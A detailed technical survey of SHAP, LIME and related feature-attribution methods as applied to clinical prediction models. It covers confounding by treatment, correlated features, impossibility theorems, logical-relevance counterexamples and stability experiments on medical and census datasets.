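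The meaning of the attribution for age also depends on the outcome. The models predict death from any cause, and older women more often die of causes other than breast cancer. A high rank for age therefore doesn't show that breast cancer is more aggressive in older women. In *Development and internal-external validation of statistical and machine learning models*, Clift, Dodwell and colleagues (2023) predicted deaths related to breast cancer among 141,765 women in England, so an attribution for age in such a model would mean something different.

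### A 2026 model tested on outside patients

Moncada-Torres and colleagues tested their models only by cross-validation within the Dutch data. Chen and Huang (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, developed an XGBoost model on 861 patients from one centre, then tested it on another 370 from the same centre and on 304 from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data. The AUC for recurrence or death within five years was 0.840 in the training data, 0.822 in the internal test and 0.762 in the TCGA patients. The C-index in the TCGA patients was 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.654 to 0.843). The model evidently works to some degree elsewhere, but the interval ranges from modest to very good discrimination.

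According to SHAP, the main contributors were endocrine therapy, the size and spread of the tumour, the share of removed lymph nodes that contained cancer, Ki-67 (a marker of how fast tumour cells divide) and chemotherapy. Endocrine therapy and chemotherapy are treatments, so the model can use them as signs of what the doctors knew, much as the model described earlier used asthma. Doctors give chemotherapy mostly for tumours they consider dangerous. They give endocrine therapy for tumours with hormone receptors, which tend to have a better outlook in the first years even without treatment. Randomised trials have shown that endocrine therapy prevents recurrences, but a SHAP attribution does not separate that benefit from the reasons for prescribing it.

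Timing can cause a further problem, because endocrine therapy usually starts weeks or months after surgery and lasts for years. If a dataset records whether a patient ever received it, some patients will be recorded as untreated because they relapsed before they could start, and the treatment will look more protective than it is. One solution is to start follow-up later. *Explainable Survival Modeling in Pediatric Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, a 2026 study of 839 children that also used SurvSHAP(t), does this in its second model to include complications that arise after the transplant. That model covers only the 721 children who reached day 100, uses the complications known by then, and predicts later deaths.

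### Using SHAP to improve a Cox model

If SHAP shows a curve or an interaction in a complex model, researchers can add it to a simple one and discard the complex model. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) automated this process. Their main data cover 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Scotland, of whom 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest, explained it with SHAP, and used the attributions to recommend which features to drop from a Cox model, which features need a curve, and which pairs of features need an interaction term.

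*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, an earlier version of the study, describes the method's rules. The method drops a feature if its mean absolute attribution is negligible compared with how much those means vary between features. It recommends a curve for a feature if the correlation between the feature's values and its attributions is between −0.1 and 0.1. To find interactions, it splits the patients by one feature, for example at age 65, and tests whether the attributions of other features differ between the two groups.

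In the published version, the method dropped 15 of 59 features. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation, and interactions between age and stroke, osteoporosis, loop diuretics (a class of drugs) and frailty. When Yan and Tsaftaris repeated the analysis with all 409 available features, the method dropped 304. The table also includes figures from the earlier version for GBSG2, a public dataset from a German breast cancer trial. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

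| Data | C-index, plain Cox | C-index, revised Cox | Slope, plain Cox | Slope, revised Cox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, 59 features | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| Falls, 409 features | 0.713 | 0.722 | 0.846 | 0.952 |
| GBSG2, 8 features | 0.665 | 0.687 | 0.963 | 0.945 |

With 59 features, the gain of 0.004 is real but tiny, and means that the revised model ranks about four more pairs of patients correctly out of every 1,000. The result with 409 features is more useful, because the revised model has 129 parameters instead of 423 and its predicted risks are much better calibrated. Penalised regression can also remove hundreds of weak features, so this result doesn't prove that SHAP was needed. Yan and Tsaftaris included a penalised Cox model with all pairwise interactions among their comparisons, but the gains they emphasise are over the plain Cox model.

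The GBSG2 gain is the largest in the table and the least certain. The researchers tested on a fifth of the dataset's 686 patients, about 137 people. They report a confidence interval from 0.687 to 0.687, which can't be right for so few patients. The revised Cox model also beat the forest that had supplied the recommendations (0.673). This would be attractive if it held up, but in one small test set it could easily be chance. The method kept all eight features and added a curve for age and 14 interactions, which is a lot for a dataset of this size.

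The recommendations are less stable than the C-index. The earlier version used 245,614 patients from the same Scottish records, recommended 221 interactions for predicting falls, and reported that existing literature supported all of its recommendations. The published version, which predicts falls within one year, has four interactions. If researchers could find support for all 221, literature support is a weak test of whether an interaction is real. The rule for curves detects U-shaped effects, but it would treat the tumour-size plateau in the Dutch data as a straight line, because attributions that rise and then level off still correlate strongly with size.

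Even so, this is one of the safer uses of SHAP. The researchers use the attributions only to find possible changes, then test the revised model on patients whose data were not used to build it. A bad change reduces accuracy somewhat in a test set, and the doctor gets a Cox model whose terms anyone can read.

### Correlated genes

Models built on omics data, such as the activity of thousands of genes in a tumour, have far more features than the models above and usually far fewer patients. The activity of many of these genes rises and falls together because the same biological process controls them. Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* that SHAP importance can be shared or shifted arbitrarily among such genes.

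Suppose six genes in one pathway carry the same information and together account for 12 points of a prediction. If the model spreads its weight evenly, each gene gets 2 points and ranks below an unrelated gene with 3. If the model uses only one of the six, that gene gets all 12 points and ranks first. A model trained on another sample of patients might use a different gene. A laboratory that took its next target from the top of the list would then pursue a different gene, even though the pathway's total had not changed. Interventional SHAP correctly shows how much the model relies on each gene, but how the model divides its reliance among the six is arbitrary.

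Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend grouping highly correlated features, for example by pathway, and reporting how much the attributions vary when patients are resampled. They consider reporting this variation especially important for rare outcomes, where a few patients can change the ranking. Anyone who groups genes after calculating SHAP values should sum each patient's signed attributions before averaging across patients. Summing the mean absolute values instead would count two genes as important even when their attributions cancel out.

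Another option is to narrow the list of genes before training. Nativel and colleagues did this in earlier work on advanced melanoma, keeping only genes close to the pathway that the drugs target. This predicted patients' response to treatment better than using all the genes. They advise treating any gene that SHAP identifies as a hypothesis to confirm in other patients or in laboratory experiments.

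### Scores that contain other features

Clinical models have a similar problem when they include both a measurement and a score calculated from it. In *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) review models that predict liver failure after surgery for liver cancer. They caution that SHAP explanations may be unstable when bilirubin, a waste product that a failing liver clears poorly, is included both on its own and in a composite score such as ALBI or MELD.

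In one model in the review, by Tang and colleagues, SHAP ranked total bilirubin first, the MELD score second and a liver clearance test third. The model also includes the Child-Pugh grade, another score based partly on bilirubin, so bilirubin enters the model three times. By the original MELD formula, tripling a patient's bilirubin from 1 to 3 mg/dL adds about 4 points to the score. Interventional SHAP nevertheless evaluates the model on hypothetical patients whose bilirubin has tripled while their MELD score stays the same. The bar for bilirubin therefore shows only bilirubin's direct contribution to the prediction, and a surgeon can't tell from the plot how much the blood test matters overall.

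Composite scores also make it hard to compare studies. The key predictors in a second model in the review, from five centres, were platelet count, age, creatinine, INR (a measure of blood clotting) and alpha-fetoprotein. None of these is among the three leading features in the model by Tang and colleagues, but MELD is calculated from bilirubin, creatinine and INR, so the two models may rely on much the same information. The simplest solution is to include either the score or its components. The Dutch breast cancer model has the same problem because it includes tumour size, lymph nodes and stage, which doctors derive largely from the other two.

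The model by Tang and colleagues had an AUC of 0.981 in a random internal test and 0.942 in 62 later patients at the same hospital. Zhang and colleagues consider these figures unusually high and think they need to be replicated independently. Because the model also uses the length of the operation and whether the patient needed a transfusion, its predictions and attributions are available only after surgery, too late to help decide whether to operate.

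### Models built from the SEER registry

Many cancer prediction models are built from the American SEER registry, which covers almost half the US population and is easy for researchers to obtain. *A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology* (Collins, Dhiman and Tsegaye, 2026) found more than 4,000 SEER-based studies over ten years, with annual output rising from 37 in 2016 to over 700 in 2023. The review looked closely at 436 studies published between January and early August 2023. Of these, 87% did not discuss whether SEER suited their purpose, 13% followed a reporting guideline and 3% mentioned a protocol. First authors at Chinese institutions wrote 94% of them, but 22% of those studies tested the model on patients in China, and 3% named the country where doctors were supposed to use it. The review concludes that many of the studies have little scientific value and exist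 mainly to improve their authors' CVs.

Their criticism applies beyond SHAP. Cox regression was the most common method in the reviewed studies, at 59%, and most studies presented their model as a nomogram, a printed scale for adding up points. But attributions are easy to add to such a paper, because software produces them from any model in minutes. In *Explainable machine learning predicts survival of retroperitoneal liposarcoma*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed six models of a rare abdominal cancer from SEER data and used both SurvLIME and SurvSHAP. They did better than most of the reviewed studies by also testing their models on patients from a hospital in Shanghai.

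Gaps in the registry affect the attributions. The standard SEER data record chemotherapy as either "yes" or "no/unknown", so an attribution for "no chemotherapy" partly reflects patients whose treatment nobody recorded. Nearly a third of the reviewed models used the patient's race. In American data, race may stand in for insurance, income and access to care, which can make a model that uses it more accurate. The resulting attribution for race would have no clear meaning for a patient in Shanghai, even if calculated correctly.

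## Mathematical results on what attributions can fail to show

The kidney and cancer studies show specific ways to misread an attribution. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove more generally that SHAP attributions can't support certain conclusions, even when they are calculated exactly. The first group asked whether an attribution shows how the model would respond if a feature changed. The second, specialists in automated reasoning, asked whether it identifies the features that determined the prediction.

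### One attribution, several possible models

Suppose a model predicts risk from eGFR alone, and half the reference patients have an eGFR of 30 and half have an eGFR of 90. With a single feature, the SHAP attribution is the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk of the reference patients. The table shows four such models for a patient with an eGFR of 60.

| Model | Risk at 30 | Risk at 55 | Risk at 60 (patient) | Risk at 65 | Risk at 90 | Attribution |
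|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 35% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0 |
| C | 35% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 5% | 0 |
| D | 15% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | +10 |

The attribution for eGFR is zero in models A, B and C, but near this patient, a higher eGFR lowers the risk in A, leaves it unchanged in B and raises it in C. Model D behaves exactly like A near the patient, but its attribution for eGFR is +10. The attribution compares the patient with people whose eGFR is 30 or 90, and their risks don't show how risk changes between 55 and 65.

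Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee called this local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

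Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear in the theorem's sense. LIME is not complete. Conditional SHAP is complete, but it is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, because it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. The theorem therefore doesn't cover LIME or conditional SHAP.

The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include ones that take any given shape near the patient and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Boosted trees don't meet it as written because they predict in steps, but one could easily build versions of models A to D out of steps. Without a richness condition the result would be false, since a user who knew that the model was linear could generally work out its slope from the attribution. The feature must also take more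 than a few values, and some reference patients must lie outside the range of interest.

Under these conditions, any rule for inferring the model's behaviour from the attribution satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

No rule does better than a coin toss, which also achieves a total of 1. Suppose a user sees an attribution of zero and must say whether risk falls or rises with eGFR. A user who answers "falls" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time for model A and 30% of the time for model C. Changing how often the user answers "falls" raises the success rate for one model and lowers it by the same amount for the other. The proof shows that such a pair of models exists for every attribution and every two behaviours a user might want to distinguish.

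Sensitivity and specificity here refer to the worst case in each group of models, so "no better than guessing" means the user has no guarantee. The user may still be right most of the time if real models rarely resemble C. A kidney specialist could rule out C, because better kidney function should not raise the risk of kidney failure. But A and B are both medically plausible, and the user can't use the attribution to tell them apart, even though only A responds to a small change in eGFR.

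Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often an attribution's sign disagrees with the sign of the model's slope in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, they found that the signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of these models. This holds when the reference values average zero, as in standardised data. But with n = 2 and every reference value at 0.8, which also meets their stated condition, the signs would disagree for only about 2% of the models.

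### Three tasks, tested on eight datasets

The theorem covers several uses of attributions. The simplest is describing local behaviour, meaning whether the output responds to a small change in a feature. For small enough changes, the model's slope is a perfect guide to this, but a SHAP value comes with no guarantee. The second is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not influence the diagnosis. The third is recourse, which means working out whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the prediction, as when a patient asks which test result to work on.

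To test whether attributions do better on trained models than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five tabular and three of images, none of them clinical. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the model's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

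The good results for LIME may not apply to the Python package's default settings, because in these experiments LIME drew its synthetic examples close to the example being explained.

The recourse test also put SHAP at a disadvantage by taking a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. This is wrong even for a linear model whenever the feature's value is below average, as with the 74-year-old compared with a geriatric ward. A user who also checked whether the patient's value was above or below average would have read the linear model correctly. The near-chance recourse results therefore partly reflect a poor interpretation of the sign, although Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that relies on that interpretation. The theorem is unaffected because it also applies to more careful interpretations.

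### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the task and then run the model on changed inputs. For a spurious feature, they suppose that the model's output can't change faster than some rate L. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ of the patient, then n random trials detect this with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 1% change in the output and a 5% range in the feature, each trial has a 40% chance of success, and five trials give a 92% chance of at least one success. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, the chance per trial falls to 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, so a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. This is still fewer than the 60,000 predictions used for each KernelSHAP explanation in Patel's census experiment.

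A boosted-tree model's predictions have no maximum rate of change because they jump at each cut-off. The trees store these cut-offs, so making one prediction between each neighbouring pair of cut-offs gives the complete curve for one feature, with the patient's other features held fixed. A hospital could show that curve next to the predicted risk. The curve would share some of SHAP's weaknesses. It would describe only the model, and changing eGFR while leaving creatinine alone would describe a patient who could not exist.

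### A deciding feature that scores zero

One example that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise is a cancer study of clinical trial eligibility criteria, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs features with more than a few values and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. Shapley values of zero can mislead for yes/no features too, but the proof is different.

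In logical terms, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. In the toy kidney model, low eGFR and albuminuria together guarantee a risk of 50%, but neither does alone, so both are relevant; diabetes is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) showed that Shapley values don't always distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones.

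*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a classifier with three features. Features 1 and 2 can each be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, which makes 12 combinations. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 7 for one combination, 4 for another and 0 for the remaining four. The case to explain has the values 1, 1 and 2, and feature 1 alone guarantees its output of 1. The average output over all 12 combinations is 17/12, or about 1.42.

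The table shows what happens to the expected output when feature 1 becomes known.

| Already known | Expected output before | After adding feature 1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Feature 2 | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Feature 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel, so feature 1 gets a Shapley value of zero. Feature 2 gets 0.083 and feature 3 gets −0.5, although neither can affect the output when feature 1 is 1. The three scores add up correctly to 1 − 1.42. All combinations of feature values are equally likely, so the features are independent, and interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores.

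The overview's second example has quantities as outputs, so it avoids the objection that 4 and 7 are class labels and averaging them is meaningless. Converted to percentages, it could be a model that predicts a 30% risk for everyone with heart failure. Without heart failure, the predicted risk is 35% with albuminuria and 15% without it. For a patient with both conditions, SHAP gives heart failure 0 percentage points and albuminuria +2.5. But removing albuminuria from the record would leave the predicted risk unchanged, while removing heart failure would raise it to 35%. Anyone can confirm this by running the model, without accepting a particular definition of relevance.

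The SHAP value of 2.5 points can be defended as part of an explanation of why this patient's risk differs from the average, but it is a poor guide to what determined the prediction for this patient. The explanation starts from the average risk of 27.5%. Learning that a patient has albuminuria raises the expected risk to 32.5% if nothing else is known. Learning about heart failure raises or lowers the expected risk, depending on the order in which the features are learned.

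### From small tables to smooth models

The first counterexamples came from a computer search through small tables of yes/no features, which left open whether larger models could fail in the same way. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that they can. For example, they showed how to construct a model with any odd number of features from three upwards in which a relevant feature gets a score of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) then extended the counterexamples to features with more than two values and to classifiers with several classes.

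In December 2024, Létoffé and colleagues extended their work to models with continuous inputs and outputs. They describe one whose output changes continuously and at a bounded rate. For the case they explain, the first feature alone fixes the output at 1 but gets a score of zero, while the second gets a non-zero score. They report that even smoother models can have the same fault. These results counter the objection that the problem comes from crude tables. However, the researchers built the models by hand to show the fault and did not fit them to data.

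### How often the failures occur

Huang and Marques-Silva counted failures in all 65,536 possible classifiers with four yes/no features. Each classifier can be applied to 16 possible patients, which makes just over a million cases. The middle column below gives their percentages. The right-hand column gives their failure counts divided by the number of cases, which is an upper limit on the share of cases with a failure because one case can contain several.

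| Failure | Classifiers with at least one failure | Share of all cases, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature scores and a relevant one doesn't | 3.96% | 0.5% |

The serious failures therefore affect a much smaller share of patients than of classifiers. Models of real diseases are also a tiny and unusual subset of all possible classifiers, most of which follow no sensible pattern.

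Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with yes/no features. No relevant feature scored zero in any of them, but irrelevant features outranked relevant ones in 3.1% to 59.4% of cases, depending on the dataset. Such rates would matter in clinical models, but it is unclear whether they occur there, because the calculation treated every combination of features as equally likely, and in patients many combinations are rare or impossible. The SHAP software introduced further errors, and its ranking of features matched the exact ranking in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases.

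The proofs for larger models reveal little about how often such failures occur. For nine features, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that a relevant feature scores zero in at least 65,534 of about 10¹⁵⁴ possible classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be far higher.

### Is logical relevance the right test?

Some of the supposed failures look like reasonable answers. Suppose a model uses blood test A for outpatients and blood test B for inpatients, and an inpatient is positive on both. One of the published counterexamples has this structure. The attributions are 0.125 for test A, 0.375 for test B and zero for being an inpatient. The zero is wrong by the logical definition, because "inpatient and positive on B" is a minimal sufficient set. But moving this patient to the outpatient clinic would not change the prediction,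 so many doctors would accept the zero.

Relevance also depends on what counts as the same prediction. If the toy kidney model labels everyone with a predicted risk above 30% as high-risk, the patient needs both low eGFR and albuminuria to get the label, so both are relevant. If the cut-off is 18%, low eGFR alone is enough and albuminuria becomes irrelevant, even though albuminuria raises this patient's predicted risk from 20% to 50%. A doctor deciding how urgently to act would want to know about that increase.

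### Corrected SHAP scores

In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a corrected Shapley value could be calculated quickly, even for fairly simple classifiers. By January 2025 the group had a practical proposal. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep Shapley's rule and blame the value function for the failures. Theirs is

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

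A feature then receives credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the three-feature classifier, feature 1 scores 1 and the others score 0. In the toy kidney model, low eGFR and albuminuria each score 0.5.

Checking a guarantee over every possible patient is too slow for complex models, so the group's software, nuSHAP, checks it only in a sample, such as the training data. A set of features counts as sufficient if no sampled patient with the same values for those features has a different prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation may not fully match the model. This could be a serious weakness with many continuous measurements, because few sampled patients will share even two or three of the patient's values, and almost any set can then look sufficient. The user can loosen what counts as the same value, but must decide by how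 much.

The corrected scores also lose information that clinicians are used to seeing. They always add up to 1, so they don't divide the patient's risk into percentage points, and they are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. In a logistic regression with 19 features, such as the sepsis model described earlier, only the full set of features fixes the predicted risk exactly, so each feature would get 1/19 unless the user allowed some tolerance or explained a yes/no label instead. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several alternatives to the correction in *Explanation Game*, one of which uses other measures of voting power.

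The April 2026 overview compares the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0 for images of handwritten digits, at most 0.43 for boosted trees, and 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. It was 0.20 for spectf, a dataset of heart scans and the closest to clinical use. These results are more mixed than Létoffé and colleagues suggest when they conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two. Low overlap shows that the two methods measure different things, but it is evidence against SHAP only for someone who already accepts the logical definition.

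### The dispute so far

Huang and Marques-Silva submitted *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* to NeurIPS, which had published SHAP. The conference rejected it in 2023, and they recommend that readers consult the public reviews. Létoffé and colleagues also quote a published defence of SHAP that acknowledges its limitations but cites its wide use and its part in discoveries reported in leading journals. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right that the defence doesn't rebut the counterexamples, though the counterexamples don't show that any of those discoveries was wrong.

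Marques-Silva and colleagues also point out that one can construct models whose exact SHAP scores are "as one wishes". A developer could therefore make a model's explanations look innocuous, so a hospital that wants to rule out bias should test the model itself instead of relying on the supplier's SHAP plots.

The group's claims have broadened. In the July 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva called rigorous explainability with LIME or SHAP "a myth", although the counterexamples above concern only SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many papers that build on SHAP.

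## Stability tests on patient data

Counterexamples built by hand leave open how attributions behave in practice. One way to find out is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, and check whether the attributions stay the same. *φ-Table* (2025) lists several things they can vary with, including the random draws, the reference data and the fitted model. In clinical work, it helps to separate four sources of change:

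| Source of change | What differs between two explanations | Does more computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The random draws that LIME or KernelSHAP makes | Yes |
| Data encoding | How the data record a fact, such as age in years or in bands | No |
| Choice of method | LIME or SHAP, or different settings of either | No |
| Choice of model | The patients, algorithm or random seed used in training | Partly, by averaging many retrained models |

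A doctor who sees two different plots for the same patient can't tell from the plots whether the difference comes from sampling noise, encoding, the attribution method or the choice of model. Researchers can measure the effects of the first three on a single trained model, but they have to train the model again to measure the effect of the fourth.

### Sampling noise

The simplest test is to run the same explanation twice. Patel did this for 120 people from a US census dataset, using a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Rerunning KernelSHAP with a new seed typically changed the attribution for age by 0.03 percentage points. As a share of each person's total, LIME's attributions varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. The order of the features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation between runs of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944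 for LIME (1 means the same order).

Sampling noise was therefore a minor problem here, with only 12 features and thousands of model runs per explanation. It would be larger with more features or fewer samples. It generally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, which is an advantage for the many clinical models that consist of trees.

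### How closely an explanation matches the model

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared LIME and SHAP on four public health datasets. They trained a 100-tree random forest on each dataset and explained it with both methods, so differences between the explanations could not come from differences between models. To measure fidelity, they checked how closely each explanation reproduced the forest's predicted probability and how often it matched the forest's yes/no prediction. The last column of the table shows how closely LIME and SHAP agreed on the order of the leading features.

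| Dataset | Records | LIME's average error in predicted probability | LIME gives the model's answer | LIME–SHAP rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 26,284 | 11 points | 93% | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 17 points | 54% | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 12 points | 98% | 0.16 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 520 | 21 points | 92% | 0.66 |

SHAP reproduced the predicted probability perfectly in all four datasets because its attributions add up to the prediction by definition, whether or not each one is sensible. In the toy kidney model, an explanation that gave all 45 points above the healthy baseline to diabetes, which the model ignores, would also score perfectly. The test can therefore reveal a poor LIME surrogate but not a poor division of the total by SHAP. Qureshi and colleagues say that the perfect score is an expected property and not evidence that SHAP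 is better.

In about 160 of the 346 retinopathy test cases, LIME's surrogate predicted the opposite of the model it was supposed to explain. A doctor could therefore be shown reasons for a positive prediction that come from a surrogate that predicted a negative.

The surrogate gave the same answer as the forest in 92% of the diabetes cases, even though its average error was larger there than in the retinopathy data. The difference probably depends on how close the forest's predictions were to 50%. The forest classified only 68% of the retinopathy cases correctly, so many of its probabilities were probably near 50%, where an error of 17 points easily changes the answer. It classified 99% of the diabetes cases correctly, so most of those probabilities were probably close to 0 or 1. LIME might have done better with another model, since the forest had the lowest F1 score, a measure of classification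 performance, of the five models tried on the retinopathy data. Qureshi and colleagues had chosen the forest for its average performance across all four datasets.

LIME's default settings may also contribute to the errors. By default, its surrogate model uses at most 10 features, so it leaves out what the others contribute. In the breast cancer data, about 25 features had a SHAP attribution larger than 1% of the patient's largest.

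Miok and colleagues tested LIME on discharge summaries by deleting the words it ranked highest and, as a control, deleting words at random. The model's confidence fell much faster when they deleted the top-ranked words. The control matters because deleting almost anything from a note might lower the model's confidence. They also name instability between runs as a problem but don't measure it. They recommend explaining phrases or medical concepts instead of single words, which might make the explanations easier to read, but they have not tested whether it would make them more faithful.

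### Small changes to the patient's data

Qureshi and colleagues also added a little random noise to every feature and explained the prediction again. Summed over all features, SHAP attributions changed by an average of 0.02 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and LIME attributions changed by 4 to 7. Some of LIME's change may be sampling noise, because LIME draws a new sample of synthetic patients for each explanation.

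SHAP did well partly because a forest's prediction changes only when a feature crosses one of the cut-offs in its trees. The noise was usually around 0.01 in the feature's own units, which is about four days for age in years. Noise that small has no effect on a yes/no feature coded 0 or 1 with a cut-off at 0.5, but it would be large for a measurement that differs between patients by only a few hundredths. Qureshi and colleagues therefore caution that the test does not show how stable the explanations are under realistic differences between patients.

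Some instability is also correct, because attributions should reflect abrupt changes in the model's predictions. For example, if a patient's eGFR is just above a cut-off below which the predicted risk jumps from 20% to 50%, a small fall in eGFR should change the attributions.

### Disagreement between LIME and SHAP

The rank agreement scores in the table cover only the top of each list. For each patient, Qureshi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between LIME and SHAP for the top two, three, four and five features, then averaged the four results. A score of 0.08 indicates almost no correlation between the two rankings of these top features.

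This score is sensitive to the order of the first two features. If both methods list the same five features in the same order, except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is −1 for the top two, 0.5 for the top three, 0.8 for the top four and 0.9 for the top five. The average is only 0.30, although most doctors would consider the two lists nearly the same.

Swaps of this kind are likely in the two datasets with the lowest agreement, because many of their features overlap. The breast cancer data include the perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, and the retinopathy data contain several related counts of the same kinds of retinal damage. LIME's poor fidelity probably also lowered agreement in the retinopathy data. Agreement varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.42 for breast cancer and 0.49 for retinopathy, so the average is a poor estimate of agreement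 for any one patient.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues found that LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients often gave contradictory attributions on four real-world datasets. More computation would not settle these disagreements, because the methods calculate different quantities.

### Age in years or age in bands

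Hospitals and researchers often group a measurement into ranges before a model or an explanation method uses it. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used XGBoost and US census data to show that this can change SHAP attributions considerably. In one example, they kept the model fixed and replaced a person's exact age with a typical age for one of 12 bands. Age fell from first to fifth in that person's SHAP ranking, although the predicted class stayed the same. They warn that someone could choose the bands to hide a model's reliance on age.

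In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each way of grouping age, and the rank of age changed by as many as 20 places for some people. This result reflects changes in both the encoding and the model. The dataset has only eight original features, so a move of 20 places is possible only because they split categories such as occupation into many yes/no columns.

Splitting a category into several columns can also cause problems. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer model with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". An explanation may give a large attribution to both columns, or to only one, even though they contain the same fact. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the attributions of all the columns in a category, which gives a single number for smoking.

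In November 2026, Patel followed up the work on age bands by testing whether the changes in attribution exceed sampling noise and whether LIME has the same problem. Patel kept the census model described above fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten bands, which had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. In all six versions, KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by between 2.4 and 59 times its sampling noise. LIME's attribution changed by more than its sampling noise in only two versions, both with three bands.

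The predictions barely changed. Between 0.8% and 5.8% of people moved to the other predicted class, and the AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. Feature rankings were also steady, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979. The top three features typically stayed the same, so someone who read only the top of a SHAP list would have noticed no change, though someone who compared the sizes of the attributions might have.

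The factor of 59 makes these results look more dramatic than they are, because KernelSHAP's noise was so small. The attribution for age typically moved by about 2 percentage points with three equal-width bands and by about 0.1 points with ten. The 0.1-point change is larger than the noise but would not matter to a doctor.

LIME's apparent steadiness is not necessarily a strength. In four of the six versions, the effect of the bands was no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs, so a user comparing single runs could not have detected it. The surrogate's fit did not reveal the effect either, because its median R² stayed at about 0.54 in every version, including those where the attribution clearly changed.

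Patel also proved that KernelSHAP gives the same result here as it would with rounded ages for both the person and the reference group. The attributions change because the model receives different inputs. Suppose a kidney model is linear in log-odds, each point of eGFR lowers the log-odds by 0.03, and the reference average is 75. A patient with an eGFR of 58 gets an attribution of 0.03 × 17 = 0.51. If the software records everyone between 30 and 59 as 45, the attribution rises to 0.03 × 30 = 0.90, assuming the reference average stays the same. SHAP calculates both values correctly, but the larger one describes a patient with worse kidney function than this patient has.

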